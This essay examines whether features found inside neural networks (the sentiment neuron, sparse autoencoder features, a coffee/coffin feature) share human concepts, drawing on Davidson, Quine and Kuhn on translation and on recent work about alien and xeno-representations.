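# Binary and Graded Matching Between Learned Model Features and Human-Named Concepts

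## Features, concepts and labels

Artificial neural networks learn from data, and nobody decides in advance what each part of a trained network will do. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, look inside trained networks to find out. They search for parts that respond to something recognisable and usually name them after concepts people already have, such as "sentiment" or "refusal". The dispute is over whether the network must have exactly the same concept for the name to fit, or whether it can have the concept in part.

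One of the best-known cases is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from the AI company OpenAI. The researchers trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network had 4,096 internal units, each holding one number that changed as the network processed the text. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using only those numbers, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit's final value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when using all 4,096 units.

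They also used the network to generate text while holding the unit at a fixed value. At +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), gave the unit its name, described it as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of the text, and said that predicting characters had "resulted in discovering the concept of sentiment". Researchers still name what they find inside models after human concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

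Someone who calls the unit a sentiment neuron could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the unit's value rises and falls with how favourable a review is. A stronger claim is that the network uses the unit roughly as people use the idea of a favourable opinion. A still stronger claim, and the one closest to OpenAI's wording, is that the network has the same concept of sentiment that people have.

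The first claim is well supported, at least for reviews, but the evidence is less clear beyond that. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron among its inputs. Accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose slightly on a set of shorter film-review sentences. On those sentences, 100 randomly chosen units usually outperformed the sentiment neuron alone, so other units also carried a lot of information about sentiment. But because the network itself was unchanged, the experiment doesn't show which units it relies on when it generates text.

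### What a feature is

For each input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *neuron* is one position in that list. A *direction* assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how far they point in that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which every other neuron has a weight of zero.

Researchers moved from neurons to directions because most neurons are hard to name. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the usual finding that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. This remains a hypothesis, and neurons can come to respond to unrelated concepts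 for other reasons.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for features. One starts from a concept. A researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't, records the network's activations, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell them apart. The probe's weights give a direction. OpenAI's review classifier was a probe. Probes only find what somebody thought to look for, and a probe that works shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

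The other way starts from the network, and the standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations in a longer vocabulary. Its encoder turns the activation list h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

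The SAE is trained to make an accurate copy with as few non-zero entries in z as possible. Each entry of z, with its direction d, is one SAE feature. Anthropic's largest SAE for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Nobody chose what each feature would respond to, so a person or another model has to read the texts on which it is active and write a *label*, a word or sentence for what the feature seems to stand for.

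"Feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit, as long as it is more active on some inputs than on others. Many researchers require more. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts a particular concept and has a causal effect on it. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfying formal definition. The looser usage is safer when testing whether a feature matches a concept, because the stricter definition already requires a match.

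Researchers find out what a feature does through an *intervention*, in which they change the feature's activity inside the running model and observe the output. *Steering* turns the feature up or down, and *ablation* removes it, typically by setting it to zero. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered a feature of the open model Llama 3.1 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with text about margaritas and mojitos. With the feature at three times its normal activity, it wrote about coffee. The researchers also tested a sentence about a Brazilian-grown part of a Swedish breakfast, which the model had completed with "100% Arabica coffee". When they steered the feature in the opposite direction, the model wrote about vitamins and protein instead.

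That feature behaved well, but another one, in a later layer and labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffin" as well as on coffee. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and had the model finish a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff". Its activations are consistent with its effect on the output, but the label doesn't fit them. The source of a mismatch isn't always obvious. For a feature labelled "exposure to hazards" that was also active on camera exposure, Ronge and colleagues could not tell whether the feature combined several concepts, the label was wrong, or the steering had failed.

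### Three things "concept" can mean

"Concept" is at least as ambiguous as "feature". Barez and colleagues use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a description for it. The word has narrower meanings in philosophy and psychology, and what someone claims by labelling a feature depends heavily on which meaning they intend.

In one sense, a concept is a rule for sorting things, and the things it applies to make up its *extension*. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this the abstractional role of concepts. For example, the Munich metro and the London metro both fall under "metro". The rule may be one that nobody can state. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, point out that even "bachelor" is hard to define as "unmarried man", since the Pope is an unmarried man but hardly seems a bachelor.

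A feature can match a concept in this sense quite easily, because a cut-off on its activity is enough to make it sort inputs, as the sentiment neuron did. But a feature in a language model sorts texts, so the coffee feature could at best match "mention of coffee", while the concept of coffee applies to the drink. Different concepts can also sort a given sample identically. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, so no one could tell a basketball feature from an orange feature using those pictures alone.

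A concept can also be a role in thought, defined by what someone who has it can do. A child who has the concept of addition can solve new sums; a person who has the concept of a whale will infer that a given whale is a mammal. Freiesleben calls this the functional role, and he combines it with the first into a test. A part of a model represents a concept if

- the part is active when the input contains instances of the concept, and
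- removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the model's predictions.

So a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. Freiesleben finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak by this test. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans don't use, but that researchers have seldom shown that a unit both tracks a concept and is necessary for the network to use it. The evidence for the sentiment neuron is stronger than for most units. It meets the first condition, and steering it changes what the network writes, which is some evidence for the second. The classifier experiments cannot show whether the network could write a scathing review without it.

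The test seems too lenient in one respect. The coffin feature is active on instances of coffee, so it meets the first condition, and interfering with it could well disturb what the model writes about coffee. But it is not a coffee feature, because it is also active on other things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add the missing requirement when they discuss a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. For the name to be right, the feature must reach its strongest activity only when the bridge is in the input. Otherwise it might be a feature for bridges, or for famous landmarks. They also allow for error, since a concept can be misapplied. The concept was clearly misapplied when Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and the model produced the sentence "I am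 the Golden Gate Bridge".

The remaining meaning is the usual one in cognitive science. The entry on concepts in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) describes a concept as a mental representation, meaning a physical item in the thinker that refers to things in the world and that the thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. Having a concept in this sense requires more than sorting things into categories. For example, English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories without needing a concept of either sound.

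A feature is a physical state of a machine, so it is at least the right kind of item, but it is doubtful whether it meets the rest of the description. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that the features SAEs recover "fall far short of human concepts", because nothing makes them combine systematically and only a fraction of them reappear after retraining from a different random start. This is a serious objection to calling features concepts in the cognitive scientist's sense, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a feature sorts texts as a concept would. On the other side, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that a small set of representations in a language model is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the processing runs automatically. If they are right,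 some of a model's representations are fair candidates for concepts in the cognitive scientist's sense, and most are closer to /r/ and /l/.

This meaning also makes it harder to explain how two people can share a concept, since no two people have the same physical item in their heads. Their separate items must have something in common, such as what the items refer to or what they do.

### Four kinds of degree

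Saying that a feature matches a concept "partly" or "to some extent" is ambiguous, because at least four different things here come in degrees.

One thing that varies by degree is how well something fits a concept. A penguin is a bird, but a poor example of one. Margolis and Laurence describe experiments in which people rated robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and were quicker and more accurate in answering that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. A chicken is still fully a bird, though, and two people could have exactly the same concept of a bird, including which birds are poor examples.

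Two parties can also differ in how well they have mastered a concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one number is negative. The child and the teacher may still share the same concept. Margolis and Laurence make the point with the plague, which many people once believed was divine punishment. Those people were badly wrong, but they must have had the concept of the plague, or they could not have disagreed with anyone about its cause.

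The subject here is how far a model and a person share a concept. The coffin feature activates on passages about coffee, which a reader would also label as coffee, but it activates on the funeral passage too, which the reader would not. We can say that the feature partly captures the reader's concept of coffee, or that it doesn't capture that concept at all and instead captures a different one, "contains the letters *coff*", which the reader can grasp just as well.

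Last, an observer can be more or less sure that a feature and a person share a concept. An 80% chance that they share it is different from their sharing 80% of it. Someone who read OpenAI's announcement and then the paper by Donnelly and Roegiest would have reason to be less confident that the network had the concept of sentiment, even though the network had not changed.

One number can be read in several ways that are easy to confuse. The sentiment neuron's 92.30% is the percentage of reviews it sorted correctly. It could be read as the degree to which the network shares the human concept, as the accuracy of a network that has the whole concept but applies it imperfectly, or only as evidence for one claim or the other. The arithmetic is the same under each reading, so choosing between them requires a view of what it means to share a concept, and there are three such views.

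*Exact sharing* is the view that two parties either have the same concept or do not share it at all. *Graded sharing* is the view that concepts can be shared in degrees. The *translation account*, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, is the view that two parties share a concept when an expression or state of one translates into an expression or state of the other.

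## Sharing a concept as being able to translate it

Translation looks like a natural test for shared concepts. If "dog" correctly translates a French speaker's "chien", the French and English speakers presumably share the concept of a dog, whereas they presumably don't share the concept behind a French word that no English expression can translate. The usual source for this idea is Davidson (1974), *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, which has a broader target. Davidson was arguing against conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise experience with different systems of categories, or *conceptual schemes*, and that what counts as real depends on the scheme. Davidson thought nobody had explained what a difference between schemes would consist in.

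### Davidson's argument

Davidson argues that people with different conceptual schemes must have different languages, but that speakers of different languages can share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other. He therefore identifies a scheme with a set of languages that all translate into one another. Two schemes differ only if translation between their languages fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partial if some range can and some can't.

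One short argument against total failure of translation is that if we could never translate some stream of noises, we would have no reason to think it was speech. Davidson believes the conclusion but thinks he has to argue for it, so he asks what, apart from being translatable, could make something a language with a scheme of its own. The answers he found in other philosophers were metaphors in which schemes *organise* or *fit* the world or our experience.

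The idea that a language organises experience doesn't help explain how a conceptual scheme could be foreign to ours. You can only organise a closet by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. In the same way, a language can only organise experience by picking out things in it, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, and a language that picks out those things is very like our own. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are true, so if a scheme is instead something that fits experience, a foreign scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.

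Everything now depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation. Davidson says we don't, and relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like this one:

"La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the Spanish sentence into English. Davidson concludes that we do not know how to apply "true but untranslatable" as a test, because our best account of truth uses translation.

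This is probably the weakest step. Tarski's requirement means that an English speaker cannot write out a theory of truth for a language that can't be translated into English. It doesn't obviously follow that the language has no true sentences. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, mentions a different objection, that schemes might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. But Goldberg thinks Davidson doesn't need this half of the argument. If a partial failure of translation could never show us that other people's concepts are radically different, a total failure couldn't either.

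Partial failure raises a problem for every interpreter. You need to know what people believe to work out what they mean, but you need to understand their words to know their beliefs in any detail. Davidson's example involves the ketch and the yawl, two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands at the back. A ketch sails by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The remark fits either of two readings: your companion may mean what you mean by "yawl" and have misjudged the boat, or may have seen the boat correctly and use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson finds the second reading more plausible if your companion has good eyes and a clear view. You choose the combination of meanings and beliefs that makes the best sense of the person.

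An interpreter of a wholly unknown language can't take nearly everything else for granted, as you can with a friend. Davidson argues that the interpreter can only begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, which is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter notes which sentences people accept as true, and when, and provisionally takes each sentence to mean whatever actually holds on those occasions. Goldberg shows why some such principle is necessary. "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white, but since snow is white and grass is green, it is also true if and only if *grass is green*. The interpreter can rule out the second reading as a translation because people say the sentence around white snow, and the interpreter assumes that they believe roughly what anyone would believe there.

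Interpretation requires charity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson thinks that what a belief is about depends on what causes it. The interpreter works out a belief's content by finding something in the surroundings that both people are responding to. If all of someone's beliefs were wrong, nobody could identify them as beliefs about anything.

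Suppose foreign speakers reject a sentence whose translation we all firmly believe. We could say that they have a different conceptual scheme, or we could adjust the translation, and what remains may look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson concludes that no general principle or evidence can force us to locate the difference in their concepts rather than their beliefs, so partial failure of translation doesn't establish different schemes. He also refuses to say that everyone has the same scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes differing, we can't make sense of their being one.

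Goldberg finds Davidson's refusal to speak of a single scheme hard to accept. By Davidson's own definition, languages that can all be translated into one another express a single scheme. Davidson later replied that speaking of one scheme suggests we understand what it would be like for there to be more than one. Goldberg answers that we can contrast the set of all languages with noises that aren't language, which seems to be enough of a contrast.

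### From whole languages to single concepts

Davidson's account is only partly all-or-nothing. The definition of a scheme is binary, since two languages either belong to the same set or don't. But Davidson lets people who share a scheme disagree on details, and he tells interpreters to make agreement as wide as they can, which is a matter of degree. He offers no theory of what it is for two people to share a single concept. He also accepts that one language may have a simple predicate whose extension no predicate in another language matches. Such gaps don't trouble him as long as they are local, because we can use the successful translation around them to say what is missing.

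The translation account applies Davidson's test to single concepts: you share the concept behind my word if and only if you have an expression that correctly translates it. Philosophers can build this account from Davidson's ideas, but it goes beyond what he argued. His interpreter works out the meanings of a whole language together, while this account applies the test to one word at a time. It also treats successful translation as proof that two people share something, a conclusion he declined to draw about conceptual schemes. And it needs a standard for translating a word correctly, while Davidson asked only for a theory that makes good sense of the speaker overall.

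Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, points out that translation need not go word for word. A language with no single word for something may have a phrase that serves, so a missing word does not show that the concept is missing. Nor does using the same word guarantee that two people share a concept. Goldberg's example is the sentence "China has over one billion people", which is true if "billion" means a thousand million, as in American English, and false if it means a million million, as in British English (at least traditionally). Two readers could disagree over the sentence while agreeing about the population. Each can easily say what the other means, so on the translation account they share both concepts and differ only over which one "billion" expresses. That seems right, which counts in the account's favour.

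Whether the translation account allows for degrees depends on whether correct translation does. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, argues that translation is not all-or-nothing, in science or in literature, and that translators have to work out a solution for each set of circumstances. If so, the translation account is compatible with people sharing concepts in degrees, provided that "closer in meaning" makes sense without a prior notion of "same in meaning". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore doubt that it does.

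But if we tolerate small differences, A's concept can match B's, and B's can match C's, without A's matching C's, which couldn't happen if matching required exact sameness. Davidson considers a version of this worry in which Saturnian translates acceptably into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian doesn't translate into English. With enough such steps, we might reach concepts wholly foreign to us. He replies that we would have only the Saturnians' word for it that they were translating Plutonian, and that we would then start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have found such a chain, but it doesn't show that no such chain could exist.

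### Quine's rabbit and too many translations

Davidson took much of his method from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who was more open to differences of degree. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Quine explains that to call a remote language radically different is only to say that the translations "do not come smoothly". Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, quotes Quine's 1981 reply to Davidson, in which a very alien scheme is just a language "awkward or baffling to translate", and notes that Quine sometimes treats the difference between schemes as a matter of degree. Awkwardness comes in degrees, but it measures how hard the translator has to work. That effort need not correspond to how much the two sides have in common, because a long and clumsy paraphrase can get the meaning exactly right.

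In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) also gives a reason to doubt that there is always one correct translation to approach. He imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess, then asks "Gavagai?" in many different situations and records when people assent, which also requires guessing which of their words means yes. If they assent in just the situations in which an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?", the two expressions match as whole sentences.

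Even so, the *word* "gavagai" might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts, rather than to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its stages and parts, and anyone who points to one also points to the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating the local word for "same". If "gavagai" means a rabbit stage, the linguist can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the answers will still fit.

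Quine's general thesis, the *indeterminacy of translation*, is that linguists could write several translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet contradict one another. He thinks no further fact would make one of them right. He also allows that indeterminacy comes in degrees. The more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker is perceiving, the less its translations can diverge, so "Gavagai" as a complete remark is much less open to rival translations than the terms within longer sentences.

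This is awkward for the translation account, because whether the speaker shares our concept of a rabbit has no answer until somebody picks a manual. One manual implies that the speaker shares it, and another that the speaker has our concept of a rabbit stage. Neither implies that the speaker has 60% of the concept of a rabbit, so this isn't a case of partial sharing.

Quine points out that a linguist who picks "rabbit" as the obvious translation assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That assumption is sensible, but the linguist didn't learn it from the speakers' answers. Davidson also accepted indeterminacy, but it didn't worry him. Goldberg quotes him as saying that it shows only that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant". A defender of the translation account could follow him and say that two people share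 a concept if any acceptable manual pairs their words. The speaker would then share our concept of a rabbit and our concept of a rabbit stage through the same word, which is odd if those are two concepts.

### Kuhn and local failure

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, came to think that some words have no good translation, whereas Quine thought there were too many. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn had described successive scientific theories as "incommensurable" and written that scientists on either side of a revolution work in different worlds. Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at explaining what things were like before a revolution, but did so in the language we use after it.

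Sankey traces how Kuhn narrowed the claim over the next decades. In the later version, most of the terms two theories share keep their meanings, and translation fails only for a small group of terms that people learn together and define in terms of one another. An example comes from the eighteenth-century theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist can often say what an old text was referring to, but Kuhn thinks a reader has to learn "phlogiston" together with the old senses of "principle" and "element" before using any of them.

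Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, explains such failures by the rule that two words for kinds of things may not apply to any of the same things unless one kind includes the other. All dogs are animals, but no dogs are cats. Using "planet" in both its old and new senses breaks this rule. For followers of Ptolemy, the planets were the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. Five of the eight bodies are planets on both lists, so the match would be fairly good on a graded measure. Kuhn sees a failure of translation, because the old and new kinds can't both belong to a single system of kinds.

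Kuhn's other example shows how demanding this standard is. He borrows from the linguist John Lyons the claim that nobody can translate "the cat sat on the mat" into French. French has "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette" for different floor coverings, and no single French statement covers all and only the situations in which the English one is true. A French speaker could presumably join the words with "or". Sankey's point about phrases applies here, and it suggests that Kuhn wants a word that names a kind, not just a way to express the same thing. On a more ordinary standard, French speakers can form the concept of a mat but don't happen to sort floor coverings by it.

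Kuhn held that people can understand a vocabulary they can't translate. They can learn it as children do, which makes them bilingual but doesn't enable them to translate. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), he argued that interpreting an old theory in a later language is possible and essential, while translating it is impossible and unnecessary. This distinction is his answer to Davidson's remark, since the historian teaches readers to use the old words instead of replacing them with modern ones.

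A defender of Davidson can reply that if English readers can learn "phlogiston" from a book in English, then English with that word added can express the old theory, and languages add words all the time. Kuhn would answer that bilinguals must always remember which community they are talking to. That is a fair point about "planet", where mixing the two uses causes confusion, but it is less convincing for "phlogiston", which has no modern use to confuse it with. The two positions are now close, because Davidson had allowed for local breakdowns amid successful translation, and Kuhn now claims only those. They still disagree about how to describe the breakdowns. Kuhn insists that the disagreement between Ptolemy and Copernicus was not simply about the facts, and Davidson thinks nothing compels us to describe it that way.

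Local failure also allows a kind of degree that is compatible with exact sharing. Two chemists may share most of their concepts but not all, so their vocabularies overlap to a degree even if each concept is either shared or not. Graded sharing requires that a single concept can be shared to a degree, which doesn't follow from this overlap.

### Whether schemes are languages

Kuhn and Wang both reject Davidson's opening step. For Kuhn, a scheme is something in the mind that has to be working before its owner can have beliefs, rather than a set of beliefs, and he thinks animals have it too. If he is right, creatures without language could share concepts, and failed translation is at most a symptom of a difference between schemes. Davidson had argued that if we separate the scheme from the language, we also have to explain how a mind with its own categories operates a language with its own structure.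 That is a reason to prefer the simpler picture, but it doesn't prove that picture is right.

Wang argues that Davidson refuted only one notion of a scheme, drawn from Quine, on which a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Nobody seriously thinks that all Chinese speakers have one scheme and all English speakers another. In Wang's view, a scheme determines which sentences can be true or false at all. For example, a Chinese physician might say that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. Wang suggests that a physician trained in Western medicine would not understand what this asserts, so she could neither affirm nor deny it. Davidson looks for differences between schemes in sentences that one side accepts and the other rejects, so he would miss this kind of difference.

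This does expose a gap in his argument. The listener in the yawl example can think of both readings, but the Western physician may not have even one. Still, the physician example gives Wang only limited support. It rests on a guess about what she would say, and another physician might answer that the claim is false because there is no such thing as yin. Wang also explains the doctrine in English, as the view that illness comes from an imbalance between yin and yang. "Causes" and "painful" translate easily into English, so the difficulty is mostly with one word and the theory behind it. Davidson could call this another local breakdown. Wang even supplies the common background by arguing that people with different schemes share everyday experience of lasting objects in space and time.

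The harder problem for Wang is distinguishing concepts from beliefs. Wang concedes that without some distinction, nobody could tell whether two schemes contain different concepts or merely go with different beliefs. Wang offers a blurred distinction, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a river and its bed. The bed stands for the sentences we are least willing to give up, which guide the rest. Which sentences belong to the bed changes over time, and no sharp boundary separates them from the others.

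Davidson denied only that there was a *clear* line, so a blurred one doesn't refute him, but it may be enough for many purposes. The two readers of "billion" plainly use the word differently and agree about the world. One of Quine's examples is much less clear. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are names for the same American coin, taken from its two sides. If a coin had the Indian on the front and something other than a buffalo on the back, an expert would call it a fake, while a novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel. Quine counts the two names as synonymous for the expert but not for the novice. One could say that the expert has a different concept of an Indian nickel from the novice, or that they share the concept and the expert knows more about coins. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between these descriptions.

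## Shared, machine-only and alien concepts

Davidson and Kuhn argued about people and their languages. In interpretability, one of the two parties is a trained network, and researchers often draw the two parties' concepts as overlapping circles, H for people and M for the machine. The overlap, H ∩ M, contains the concepts both have. H − M contains the concepts only people have, and M − H contains those only the machine has.

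The drawing comes from the interpretability researcher Been Kim, who gave the keynote *Beyond interpretability* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. Kim argued that the ultimate goal is a language that lets people learn from AI. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and it became the standard example of something in M − H. The move itself is not a concept, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of. They say nobody yet understands what that pattern was.

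### Alien concepts

The two circles don't separate the concepts in M − H that people could come to grasp through effort, a good translation or a good explanation from those that may be permanently out of reach. This difference matters a lot for interpretability, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mark off a further region inside M − H for *alien concepts*, which play a causal role in the model's computation but are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms.

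This definition conflates learning a concept with translating it, which Kuhn kept separate. If he was right, people could learn a machine concept without being able to translate it, and it isn't clear whether Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call that concept alien. They worry that people will never comprehend alien concepts, so the test they need is probably whether people can learn a concept.

If a model's behaviour depends mostly on alien concepts, interpretability can't explain much of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more hopeful conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is only that people can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people can take as long as they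 need and use memory aids and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for either version. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so a defender could save the strong principle from any counterexample by narrowing the class. They draw an analogy with the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The analogy doesn't carry over easily, because a person with enough time could work through every multiplication a language model performs and arrive at the right next word without understanding why the model produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation has to compress what it explains in a way that helps someone understand it, and a step-by-step simulation doesn't do that. A theorem about translation would be more useful. The theory of *natural latents* is an attempt at one, and looks for conditions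 under which one model's variables must translate into another's.

They think the whole field depends on the weak principle, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction. That seems too strong. Someone who wants to detect one dangerous behaviour needs to understand only that behaviour, which may be possible even if most of the model stays obscure.

### What counts as an adequate counterpart

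Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, draw the picture differently. Their M contains the distinctions that one particular model represents and uses. Their H is the part of M that someone can "adequately" relate to concepts available to human interpreters. They call whatever remains *xeno-representations*:

X = M \ H

Every representation in the model then belongs to either H or X. This division leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

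Pierucci and colleagues make H a set of the model's own representations, which is tidier than the two circles. A set difference such as M − H only makes sense if we can say when a member of one set is the same thing as a member of the other. If concepts are physical items in a thinker, no item is in both circles, so the two circles need an extra rule for when two separate items count as one concept. Their version doesn't need that rule, but its rule for membership in H depends on the word "adequately", which they don't define.

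One of their hypothetical cases shows how much depends on that word. Imagine a feature that is active on all of these:

- a deceptive promise in a conversation
- a cadence in music that avoids the expected ending
- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program
- a picture in which the apparent main object turns out to be part of the background

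A person would probably label this feature "violated expectation". Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model may be tracking something more precise, which the label only approximates. The same feature therefore belongs to H if a good approximation is enough, but to X if the match must be exact.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even between human and machine concepts that seem to lie in the overlap. They write that researchers studying the sentiment neuron found "a machine concept that has some overlap with human concepts", not a human concept. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so this is an expectation rather than a finding. If they are right, requiring an exact match would leave H ∩ M nearly empty. Sentiment would then fall in the same region of the diagram as the unknown pattern behind AlphaGo's move,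 and the diagram would no longer show the intended contrast between them.

Hewitt and colleagues' remark about the neuron also uses "overlap" in a new sense. The circles can only show overlap between *sets of concepts*, such as the two chemists' vocabularies. Hewitt and colleagues describe overlap between two single *concepts*, where some things fall under both. Believers in graded sharing mean this kind of overlap.

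Someone who holds the translation account could say instead that H contains the representations we can translate. Davidson would then be suspicious of X, because he doubted we could have grounds for finding concepts where translation fails. Pierucci and colleagues partly answer this by separating *designating* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers can pick out a direction by its coordinates, record when it is active and show by intervention what it does, all without knowing what it stands for. That would be evidence of a stable, working distinction, obtained without translation. Davidson could reply that it is evidence of a mechanism and not of a meaning, since the metal strip in a thermostat also tracks temperature reliably and has predictable effects. So a xeno-representation could exist without being a concept in any demanding sense.

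### Counting properties

To show that there is room for xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues give an argument about the sizes of infinite sets.

1. At a given point in its processing, the network's state is a list of activations. Let Z be the set of all possible states.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so we can treat any property as a subset of Z. "The refusal direction exceeds threshold t" is one example. The set of all possible properties is the power set P(Z).
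3. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, mathematics or computer code. We could number all such strings in one endless list, so there are only countably many.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so there are only countably many describable properties.
5. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, Z is infinite. Cantor's theorem then implies that P(Z) is uncountable.
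6. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

It is possible to see directly why descriptions run out. Take the numbered list of descriptions and an endless list of different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Now build a property Q by this rule: sₙ has Q unless description number n picks out a property that sₙ has. Q disagrees with description 1 about s₁, with description 2 about s₂, and so on down the list, so no description on the list picks out Q. (The rule does describe Q, but only by talking about the whole list and what its entries mean, which requires a richer language than the one on the list.)

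The mathematics is right, but we can learn very little about neural networks from it, because the same steps apply to a mercury thermometer whose column can stand at any height on a continuous scale. There are uncountably many sets of heights, and most of them have no description, but nobody concludes from this that thermometers have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of Z are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that we need evidence about trained models to learn which properties the models use.

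Another problem is that the argument is about properties that no finite string can *designate*, including strings of code or coordinates, while xeno-representations are supposed to be things that researchers can designate but not *interpret*. A real network is a finite program with finitely many stored numbers, so anyone could in principle designate a distinction it computes by writing down the program and the rule for reading the distinction off. The proof therefore would not cover any xeno-representation in a real network.

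Pierucci and colleagues deal with real networks separately. Since these store numbers to a limited precision, Z is finite. If it has N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and any one of them could be described by a list of states, but the list may be far too long to use. A network with only ten units, each either on or off, would have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these properties can be summarised, because a full list for one takes 1,024 yes-or-no answers and fewer than one property in a thousand has a description shorter than 1,014.

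This version is closer to the real worry, because people can only work with short descriptions. But models don't learn properties at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network generalises to new inputs to the extent that it has learned regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. Language models also learn mainly from text that people wrote, so Pierucci and colleagues expect substantial overlap with human categories. The number of possible properties is therefore a poor guide to how many of the properties a model uses lack a human counterpart, and there could be none.

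### Looking for unfamiliar concepts

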